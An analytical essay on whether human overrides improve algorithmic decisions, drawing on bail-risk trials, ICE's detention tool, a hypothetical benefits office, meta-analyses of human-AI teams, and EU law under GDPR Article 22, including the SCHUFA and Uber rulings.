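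Judges in a sister trial in Utah overruled the PSA far more often. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from files without a hearing. When the tool recommended release, judges required cash bail about 80% of the time if they did not see the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they did. (The paper's own figures, 52.7% and 46.1%, are shares of all cases.) The tool therefore changed the result in roughly 8 of every 100 such cases, though someone who knew only the 72% rejection rate would probably conclude that judges ignored it.

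Neither trial shows which part of the printout mattered. A Utah judge without it had to look up the defendant's criminal history online, so some of the effect may have come from having that history at hand rather than from the recommendation. The result may also depend on which judges took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigns Dane County cases to simulated judges to study how the judges' habits of responding to a score would change the estimated effect.

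### Uses that need no cooperation from the operator

Even if Henk never looks at a recommendation, the city can store it. When a claimant appeals, a reviewer could begin with the claims on which Henk and the software disagreed. The same record could hurt Henk if a lawyer asks why he paid a claim that the software had flagged. He has still ignored the algorithm in these cases, unless the thought of the lawyer affects his decisions, for instance by making him more cautious.

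A record helps only the people who can see it. American immigration officers print a summary of their detention tool's result for each person's file. But *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that the result is hidden from the migrants, their lawyers and the judges who review detention. Evans and Koulish got the scoring rules and data on 1.4 million assessments only after years of freedom-of-information requests, a lawsuit and a settlement.

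Hospitals sometimes run silent trials, in which an algorithm analyses current patients but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. Researchers later compare the output with the clinicians' decisions and with what happened to the patients. Because the output cannot influence care, the comparison is fair and a wrong prediction cannot harm a patient. However, a silent trial doesn't show how clinicians would respond to the output if they saw it.

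The Dane County cases in which the judge didn't see the score provide a similar benchmark. Nobody knows how the defendants who got cash bail would have behaved if the judge had released them on a signature, so Ben-Michael and colleagues work out the range of results that these missing outcomes allow. They still conclude that decisions based on the PSA alone would have been wrong significantly more often than the judge's, for both missed court dates and new violent crime. In particular, more people who would have caused no trouble would have had to post cash bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The results in these cases therefore gave the judge a good reason to keep overruling the PSA.

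Overruled recommendations can also help people build a better system. If judges always followed a tool's recommendation to jail defendants, nobody would learn how those defendants would have behaved if released. A judge who releases some of them supplies that information. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County data to derive new scoring and recommendation rules that should, with high probability, do better than the existing ones. The city could learn from Henk's decisions in the same way, but only if it records how his claims turn out.

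An ignored algorithm can also make decisions look more rigorous than they are. The city could truthfully announce that a computer screens every claim for fraud, even though Henk does nothing with the results. This reverses the case that worried Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, in which a person is in the loop only for show. The appearance of rigor benefits the city and harms the public, who may trust the decisions more than they should.

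### A detention tool that followed its officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an automated tool since 2012 to recommend whom to detain. The tool scores each person separately for danger to the public and risk of absconding. At first, it could recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of bond, or release, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. The supervisor had the final say in every case and had to explain any override.

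The tool is sometimes said to have been changed to fit what officers were already doing, and this is true of one change, made in January 2014. Evans and Koulish quote a memo in which headquarters said it wanted to align the tool more closely with the agency's priorities and with staff's "actual Detain/Release decisions", and expected fewer overrides as a result. Before the change, a conviction for drug possession in the previous five years scored 2 points, and a total of up to 4 counted as a low risk to the public. Afterwards, the conviction scored 4, and the limit for low risk was 3. The tool could no longer recommend release for somebody whose only offence was such a conviction, so a supervisor could detain that person without having to override a release recommendation and explain why.

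Evans and Koulish found that the agency based this change on supervisors' past decisions, not on evidence that people rated low-risk went on to commit crimes. The two sued the agency and strongly oppose its use of detention, but the memo and the scoring rules are the agency's own documents. The revision also made the tool recommend release more often for people with family ties and no criminal record, so its recommendations moved closer to officers' decisions on both detention and release.

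The tool was revised again in February 2015, this time to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to a person's flight risk score, although 9 were enough for the highest category. Evans and Koulish argue that the scores had become a "veneer of risk", since a person's arrival date does little to predict whether they will abscond.

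In 2017 the agency stopped the tool from recommending release. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security's explanation that this brought the tool into line with an executive order by President Trump. A lawsuit over the agency's New York office, quoted in The Intercept (2020), argued that if officers were judging each person by the stated criteria, they should have released a larger share of people after 2017, because more of those they arrested qualified for release.

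Before this change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations. Yet Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the change cut actual releases by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. When officers still chose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Officers were now following the tool, which had followed them three years earlier, in 2014. Hausman relies on the suddenness of the change to separate its effect from slower shifts in policy, although new instructions to supervisors at the same time could have had a similar effect.

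### Remove the algorithm and see what changes

The city could run a fairer version of the same test on its fraud program. For a random half of Henk's claims, it would keep the program running in the background but switch off everything it does for him, then compare the two halves. Hiding only the recommendation would miss the effects of the sorted list and the income totals. Besides payments, the city should compare which claims he opened first, how long he took, what reasons he gave, how many appeals succeeded and how many frauds came to light. If the halves differ, the city can restore one function at a time until it finds the one responsible.

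The test needs many cases. The Dane County comparison of judges' agreement with the PSA had about 950 cases in each group and a standard error of 2 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real effect of 2 or 3 points. A week without any visible change in Henk's work would be very weak evidence of no effect.

Even when a program's output changes no decisions, the stored output can show whether the program is worth repairing. In the second fraud office, acting on the flags would have prevented a lot of harm, so the city should keep the program and find out why Henk rejects it. He may need fewer false alarms, or a quick way to check a flag. In other cases, the program predicts the wrong thing. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would make a difference. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that take both into account, but they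 have only set out the framework and haven't built a score for judges to use.

A program may be too unreliable to guide decisions but still help reviewers find mistakes. The city should then use it only for audits and not show its output to caseworkers, because it would waste their time and might sway them. This makes sense only if someone has the time to read the cases it flags and the authority to correct them.

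The city should withdraw the program if it helps neither caseworkers nor reviewers and there is no plan to use its data. Even a program that everyone ignores costs money. In Dane County, court staff had to search online records to calculate each score. Organisations may have to work out such costs themselves, since a review cited by Meyer found that only nine of 1,836 papers on decision support in hospitals dealt with the cost of introducing it. If the city withdrew the program, it would also have to stop telling the public that a computer screens every claim for fraud.

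## When case-by-case judgement beats both habits

Saskia's approach falls between Marijke's and Henk's. She considers whether each recommendation is right, then accepts or rejects it. This is what the city hoped for when it gave caseworkers the final say. Researchers call the goal selective reliance, which means accepting recommendations mostly when they are right and rejecting them mostly when they are wrong. But Saskia can also make more mistakes than either of her colleagues, depending on her discernment, which is her ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

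### The price of considering advice

Lehner and colleagues worked out how much discernment a person needs. In the invented example from their paper, the user is right 60% of the time alone and 40% of the time after studying and rejecting a recommendation. The decision aid itself is right 70% of the time. If the user accepts a share $a$ of the recommendations without any idea which are good, the chance of a right decision is

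$$0.7a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.3a.$$

Accepting half the advice gives 55% accuracy, which is worse than never looking at the aid. Accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of advice accepted, reaching 70% when the user accepts everything. If the aid were right less than 40% of the time, accuracy would fall as the user accepted more, and the user should ignore the aid. A user who can't tell good advice from bad therefore always does best with one of the two habits.

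Discernment adds two quantities. Let $g$ be the share of good advice that the user accepts and $b$ the share of bad advice. With $p$ for the aid's accuracy and $u$ for the user's accuracy after rejecting advice, the chance of a right decision becomes

$$p\,g + u\,\big[p(1-g) + (1-p)(1-b)\big].$$

A user who accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad advice is right 66% of the time.

| How the user treats the aid | Right decisions |
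|---|---|
| Never looks at it | 60% |
| Accepts half the advice at random | 55% |
| Accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad | 66% |
| Accepts everything | 70% |

So even a fairly discerning user does worse than one who accepts everything. In 100 cases, the discerning user rejects 42 recommendations, half of which were right, and replaces them with their own answers, which are right 40% of the time.

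To find the break-even point, set the expression above greater than $p$ and rearrange:

$$\frac{1-b}{1-g} > \frac{p\,(1-u)}{(1-p)\,u}.$$

The left side is the user's rejection rate for bad advice divided by their rejection rate for good advice. In this example it is 2.3, below the 3.5 on the right side, so the user does worse than one who accepts everything. A user who rejected 70% of bad advice and 20% of good advice would reach 3.5 and do exactly as well as one who accepts everything.

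Case-by-case judgement outperforms both habits more easily when the aid is less accurate. Lehner and colleagues also consider an aid that is right 55% of the time and a user who accepts 90% of its good advice and 10% of its bad advice. That user is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for always ignoring the aid and 55% for always accepting it.

Lehner and colleagues would start by assuming that users cannot tell when the aid is wrong, because a user who could spot its mistakes before working on the problem would be a weaker problem-solver outdoing a stronger one. This argument is persuasive if the user and the aid have the same information, but less so in the benefits office, where Saskia may know that a claimant's employer went bankrupt last month.

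Their equation needs one change for her job. It assumes that a user who rejects advice is equally likely to be right whether the advice was good or bad. If the only options are "approve" and "refuse", an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1-b}{1-g} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right side is 2.3 for software that is correct 70% of the time and 49 for software that is correct 98% of the time. Suppose Saskia reads every file, reaches the correct conclusion on 90% of claims, and overrides the software whenever she disagrees. She then rejects 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, a ratio of 9. With the more accurate software, her overrides lower accuracy from 98% to 90%, the same as if she had worked without it.

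She would do better to override the software only when the file plainly contradicts its recommendation, for example when it has used a payslip from the wrong year. If she caught half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 1 in 200 of the right ones, her ratio would be 100. In 1,000 claims she would correct ten mistakes and introduce about five. That is only slightly better than Marijke's result, because good software makes few mistakes.

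### How well people override in practice

Experiments mostly show a loss like the one in Lehner and colleagues' example. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. A hospital that only compared its doctors with and without AI would see only the gain.

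When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the loss came largely from people rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. For every 100 reviews, people's overrides added four more mistakes than they removed. The AI also got 73% of bird pictures right, but people alone got 81% and people with the AI got 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, and both results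 fit that well.

Newer AI systems have not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, they found that people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results measured the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The team also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

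Most of the people in such experiments have little experience and little at stake, while bail judges have plenty of both. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2017 estimate that machine-learning models could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That estimate compares judges with a model, but it would be more useful here to know what happens when judges see an algorithm's advice and can override it.

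Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Strict judges see less misconduct than lenient ones because they release fewer people, so the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge did. They couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but cases reached the judges more or less at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants whom lenient judges released.

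They found that overrides raised misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random, like Lehner and colleagues' user who accepts half the advice blindly. The remaining 10% did better.

The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence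 while on release.

The 10% figure warrants some caution. *Man and machine* notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so the skilled group is about six people. A different algorithm could also produce a different result, as in Dane County, where the judge did better than the risk assessment.

The most encouraging evidence on overrides comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a glitch showed call workers the wrong risk scores for some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that workers sent 66% of the cases marked as mandatory to investigation, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score to investigation, compared with around 30% of the rest.

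The later investigations suggest that the workers were right about the families and did not merely agree with a better calculation. Among investigated cases in that score range, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers spotted the tool's mistakes partly because the county's records still contained the correct family history, and partly because the workers had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who join later may be worse at spotting its mistakes.

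The Allegheny result shows that workers had some discernment, but nobody tested whether they had enough to beat the habit of following every correctly calculated score. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) treats the county as an exception, and concludes from other studies that people's judgements about when to depart from an algorithm are typically wrong. The evidence as a whole supports only the narrower conclusion that overrides help when the operator has useful information that the software lacks and knows what to do with it. Many operators don't meet both conditions.

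### More agreement is not better judgement

An organisation that wants better overrides can change the design of the screen, the rules or the job. A change improves discernment only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. If both rates rise together, people are just agreeing more. More agreement may still help when the software is better than they are, but then accepting all its advice would help even more.

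*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges who face re-election become much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then return to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changes, so public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

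The recommendation itself can have a similar effect. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that adding a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She thinks it changed how risky certain decisions were for judges, presumably by protecting a judge who follows official advice from blame, even if that judge is no better at telling which defendants are dangerous.

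### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations can help. If the screen shows that the software refused a claim because of a high income, Saskia can check the income. But an explanation can also make bad advice more convincing.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this with 200 people, who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw an explanation of which features of the car had influenced the AI. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, so the researchers tampered with its inputs until it was right on only half of the cars. At that accuracy, its advice was no better than chance unless the explanation helped people spot the mistakes.

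On average, participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice about once in the twelve cars, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. People who found the AI more transparent followed more of both its right and its wrong advice, by almost the same amount (0.174 and 0.173 on a standardised scale). When the researchers held constant people's trust in the AI's competence and their feeling that it was responsible for the result, those who saw the AI as more transparent followed less wrong advice. But both attitudes rose with perceived transparency, and together they outweighed this benefit.

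This is limited evidence against explanations. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but measured transparency and trust with a questionnaire, so these links are correlations. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200. The experiment gives a plausible account of how explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens.

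The pooled studies don't settle the question either. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or from telling people how confident the AI was. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But an explanation that just persuaded people to agree with an AI better than they were would have the same effect, so this isn't evidence that people could tell when to trust it.

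Stated confidence has more promise than that average suggests, if it picks out cases where the person can do better. Lehner and colleagues suggested that an aid should flag its own weak advice, such as when a lot of data is missing or a small change in the inputs would reverse the recommendation. They also cite a 1987 experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how a system worked dramatically improved performance. Teaching caseworkers when the software tends to fail could take only an afternoon. But Lehner and colleagues also point out that developers who want to sell a product are unlikely to advertise its weaknesses.

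### Finding out who was right

Saskia can't learn which recommendations to distrust if nobody tells her how her decisions turned out. Most laboratory participants have the same problem. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

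Feedback made the biggest difference when people also saw explanations. The figures again compare the person-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

| What people received | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This would account for the mixed results for explanations. Saskia can learn from an explanation why the software refused a claim, but she can learn only from experience whether that kind of reason is usually sound. Berger and colleagues caution that only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and that no study randomly assigned who got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

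Feedback would also be slower and more expensive in an office than in a laboratory. An auditor would have to work out the right answer, because the software's answer can't be used to check itself. If a careful audit takes half an hour, auditing 20 claims a week would take ten hours. If the software is right 98% of the time, 20 randomly chosen claims a week would include, on average, less than one wrong recommendation a fortnight. The city should therefore audit the claims on which Saskia and the software disagreed, plus a smaller random sample to find mistakes that both missed.

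### Deciding first, and pausing to think

Having Saskia record her own decision before she sees the recommendation is a way to measure the recommendation's influence, but it might also improve her decisions. Matschak and colleagues recommend it, although they didn't compare it with showing the advice first. She has to look at the evidence herself, so a disagreement with the software is informative, though it doesn't show who is right. Participants in the car experiment answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they still gave up right answers for wrong ones.

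The gain depends on what happens after a disagreement. Suppose again that caseworkers are right on 90% of claims and the software on 98%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 116 of every 1,000 claims, and the software will be right on 98 of those. If Saskia always sticks to her answer, she will make 100 mistakes, compared with Marijke's 20. If an equally good colleague reviews and settles the disputed claims, the total falls to about 14. This improves on Marijke's total only if the colleague is right on at least 85% of the disputed claims, which may be optimistic, since a file that confuses one caseworker will often confuse another.

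Forced reflection is easier to introduce. The screen could make Saskia wait ten seconds, answer a question or write down a reason before she confirms a decision. But a prompt to think doesn't show her what to check, and the word "verify" made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator. Requiring a written reason only for overrides is worse, because it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. If the city wants reasons, it should ask for them as often when Saskia accepts a recommendation as when she overrides one.

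Jovchevski and colleagues propose two more specific tools, which they expect to reduce automation bias. A reflection machine asks operators questions about their decision instead of giving them another answer. A defeater, a term from philosophy, is information that counts against a belief, such as a warning that the software has seen few applicants with this kind of income. Defeaters seem more likely to help operators judge when to follow the advice, because a good one appears only when there is a particular reason to doubt it. If a reflection machine asks the same question on every claim, operators could soon start dismissing it without thinking.

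### Planted errors and fewer alerts

An office can also plant errors by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal work. Airport security similarly projects fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Planted errors make checking more rewarding. If each check takes ten minutes, adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 genuine recommendations would cut the time Saskia spends per mistake found from 500 minutes to about 255.

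Planted errors also measure a caseworker's discernment, provided the city counts how often she rejects correct recommendations too. Otherwise she could score perfectly by rejecting everything. A small test gives only a rough estimate, though. With 20 planted errors, a caseworker who catches half on average could easily catch as few as six or as many as 14.

The work has its own drawbacks. Someone has to invent convincing mistakes and make sure no family receives a letter based on one. If the fake claims look artificial, caseworkers may learn to recognise them and go on missing genuine errors.

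For doctors who dismiss drug warnings, the more urgent problem is the number of false alarms. At the hospital where doctors saw 48 alerts per admission, only about four mattered. A filter that removed 40 of the 44 trivial alerts, but also one of the important ones by mistake, would leave seven alerts, three of them important. If doctors used to act on two of the four important alerts, they would have to act on more than two of the remaining three for patients to benefit.

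That could well happen once nearly half the alerts are worth reading, but the hospital should measure whether it does. It could also sort alerts into tiers, so that only the most dangerous combinations interrupt the doctor and the rest appear in a list at the side of the screen. The warning the filter misjudged would then still be visible. Both changes mainly improve the advice, so the doctor would have fewer bad alerts to judge but might be no better at judging any one of them.

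### Giving each case to a person or a machine

All these designs have a person and a machine deciding the same case. The alternative is to decide in advance who takes it. Lehner and colleagues describe a user who first judges whether they could solve a problem alone, and who makes this judgement correctly 70% of the time. If the user thinks so, they ignore the aid, and otherwise they accept its advice. With the original accuracies of 60% and 70%, the result is

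$$\underbrace{0.7 \times 0.6}_{\text{solves it alone}} + \underbrace{0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.7}_{\text{relies on a correct aid}} = 0.742.$$

This beats both habits without the user ever having to judge the aid's advice, assuming that choosing takes no time and that the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the user's.

Software can also decide which cases to leave to a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a method called learning to defer, in which the algorithm either answers or passes the case on, based on its own accuracy and the person's. In a medical study they cite, a similar method diagnosed patients more accurately than either people or the software alone.

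There is still little experimental evidence from other fields. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.22, but this could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues again link dividing the work to better results, compared with both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. They warn that those experiments may have had other advantages.

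The clearest advantage of sorting is how little time it takes. Suppose the benefits software makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 claims, and can flag 40 claims that include 12 of those mistakes. A caseworker decides those 40 from the file and the software decides the rest. The table compares this with the other arrangements, assuming each reading of a file takes ten minutes.

| Who decides | Mistakes in 1,000 claims | Reading time |
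|---|---|---|
| The software decides everything | 20 | None |
| A caseworker decides everything from the file | 100 | 167 hours |
| A caseworker decides first and a colleague settles disagreements | 14 | 186 hours |
| A caseworker decides only the 40 flagged claims | 12 | 7 hours |

The figures are invented, and the last row depends on a good flag. If caseworkers are no more accurate than the software on the flagged claims, getting only 70% right, the office gains nothing. Eight mistakes also remain among the 960 claims that no caseworker reads, so somebody would still have to audit a random sample. But even a mediocre flag points caseworkers to claims where their attention might help, which a general instruction to be careful can't do.

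### What average accuracy leaves out

All these comparisons count mistakes as equally bad. A person who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster. If the software makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, one of them might be a thousand times as harmful as the others. An operator who catches half of these disasters but adds 50 ordinary mistakes per 1,000 decisions would lower accuracy and still prevent a great deal of harm. Trials are also likely to miss such cases. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 decisions, a trial with 2,000 decisions has a 98% chance of containing none.

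The objection is right about what matters, but it assumes that operators notice the worst mistakes. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment in which Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students in Zurich to predict other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. The students were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did.

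The call workers in Allegheny County did much better. When a family's true score called for a mandatory investigation, showing workers a score more than 12 points too low made little difference to how often they sent the case for investigation. Information probably explains most of the difference between the two groups. The students had only a short profile, so a large error looked much like a small one, while the call workers had the records and had heard the call. An organisation that keeps a person in place to prevent disasters should therefore give that person information that would reveal one.

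Overrides can make decisions less fair, as they did for Black defendants in Kentucky. Pruss describes the opposite in Virginia, where following a risk tool would have led judges to give young people longer sentences. Judges often didn't follow it, which prevented some of that harm but also some of the tool's benefits. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' overrides made racial gaps worse.

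An average can't show which of these is happening, but the city could help find out by checking whether Saskia overrides the software equally often for claimants from different groups whose claims look alike. Fairness and accuracy need not conflict. Angelova and colleagues found that the skilled tenth of the bail judges they studied beat the algorithm on both.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that the right policy on overrides depends on the judges, since strict rules would waste the skill of the best ones and wide discretion would let the rest override the algorithm freely. But the skilled judges had much the same politics and years of experience as the others. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, which is hardly enough to select judges by. A court would have to measure each judge's decisions, and judges may object to that more than to the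 algorithm.

Legitimacy is harder to measure. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes that people may prefer human decisions for moral reasons, because they value individual justice, even if a rule would be more accurate. Evidence about accuracy can't refute this preference. But a human decision satisfies it only if the person has actually considered the case, so the preference doesn't support Marijke, or a judge who overrides an algorithm on a hunch.

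In the benefits office, the city could satisfy this preference without accepting more mistakes. If a caseworker decides first and a colleague settles the disagreements, a person reads every family's file and the office makes about 14 mistakes instead of 20. This takes 186 hours of reading for every 1,000 claims.

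## How the law decides whether a human took the decision

Letting Marijke confirm every recommendation without opening the file saves the city a lot of time but may break the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit claim has legal effects. It is less clear whether a refusal counts as solely automated if Marijke confirmed it.

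An algorithm's influence comes in degrees, but a decision either falls under Article 22 or doesn't. In guidelines last revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the automatic result without any actual influence on it, which describes Marijke well. They rejected the literal reading of "solely", which would let any organisation escape the rule by adding a person who clicks "confirm".

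### What Article 22 forbids

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. There are exceptions where full automation is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, and where the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person has the right to get a human to intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

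For a benefits office, the most likely exception is a national law. Under such a law, the city could let the software refuse claims by itself, as long as claimants could ask for a person to review the refusal. But if Marijke did the review and confirmed the refusal, as she confirms everything else, the claimant would gain nothing. The standard for real human involvement therefore matters even where full automation is legal.

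The classification also affects what claimants can find out. If a decision is automated, the organisation has to tell them so and give them meaningful information about the logic behind it. Those particular duties don't apply if a human took the decision.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers took the actual decisions.

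A German court asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's calculation of the score could nevertheless be an automated decision. The CJEU reasoned as follows:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in Article 22. It covers any act that affects a person significantly, so calculating a score can be a decision.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically from personal data, so this decision was based solely on automated processing.
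3. The score affected applicants significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.
4. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. Article 22 prohibits it unless one of the exceptions applies.

In interpreting "solely", the Court considered only how SCHUFA produced the score. It considered what the bank did with the score separately, when assessing how strongly the score affected the applicant. The score could therefore be an automated decision even if a loan officer had full power to lend to people with low scores.

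The Court chose this reading mainly because a narrower one would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal could be a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could demand one from the bank if its refusal was automated, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The same score can therefore count as an automated decision at one bank but not at another. Suppose three banks buy scores from SCHUFA. One refuses every applicant with a low score, another refuses 96 in 100, and the third never looks at the score. At the first two, the score clearly plays a determining role. At the third, it affects nobody, so there is no automated decision. SCHUFA couldn't discover this difference by examining its own software, because the difference depends entirely on what the banks do.

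The ruling is less useful for judging a bank that refuses 60 in 100, because the Court used the German court's phrase, that the bank "draws strongly" on the score, without saying how strong that reliance must be. A commentator on Mondaq asks what the phrase means in practice and what features would identify it.

Even "almost all cases" can mislead, because a lender can agree with a score without relying on it. Suppose two banks each refuse 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. At one, the loan officers see only the applicants' scores. At the other, they study income and debts and would have refused 90 of those 96 without any score, so the score added only six refusals. The CJEU didn't have to address this problem because it was asked about a lender already assumed to draw strongly on the score.

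It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies to the benefits office, where one organisation both runs the software and takes the decision. The gap that worried the Court would be smaller there, because the city can find out how its own software works. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment broadly, to mean that a decision is automated if it rests decisively on an earlier automated one, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise.

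Marijke's refusals would then fall under Article 22, because she contributes nothing of her own and the recommendation determines the result. Henk's decisions would not, because the software has no influence on them. Article 22 protects people from decisions by machines, so it does not protect them from a caseworker who ignores software that is more accurate than he is.

### Uber's risk team

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether employees at Uber were really taking decisions. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, explains that Uber's software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then decided what to do. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts besides the software's information.

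A lower court had accepted this in 2021. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court found "meaningful human intervention" because a specialised team investigated each signal and two employees had to agree before an account was closed.

The appeal court examined what the team had done in these four cases. It ruled that the decisions on three of the drivers were solely automated, because Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced them and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the court's view that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than a "purely symbolic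 act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also says the court rejected Uber's reliance on a human in the loop.

A written procedure was enough for the lower court but not for the appeal court. The appeal court's stricter approach fits better with the research on how people use automation. Working in pairs didn't help the students in Skitka's flight simulator, so requiring two employees to agree may not help either.

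An interview is imperfect evidence, though. An employee could listen to a driver and then do whatever the software recommended. Another might never ring the driver but spend an hour studying the trip records. The court's approach is still reasonable, because Uber could show what its staff had done much more easily than the drivers could.

On the same day, 4 April 2023, the court also ruled on another case against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers wanted to know, among other things, their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides. The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information, as Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Across the Uber and Ola cases, it treated fraud scores, driver ratings, prices, ride allocation and account closures as automated decisions.

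In a later case, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", rather than the symbolic review disputed earlier. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block, and low customer ratings led to a temporary or permanent one. These deactivations were at level 7 or higher on the 1978 scale of automation.

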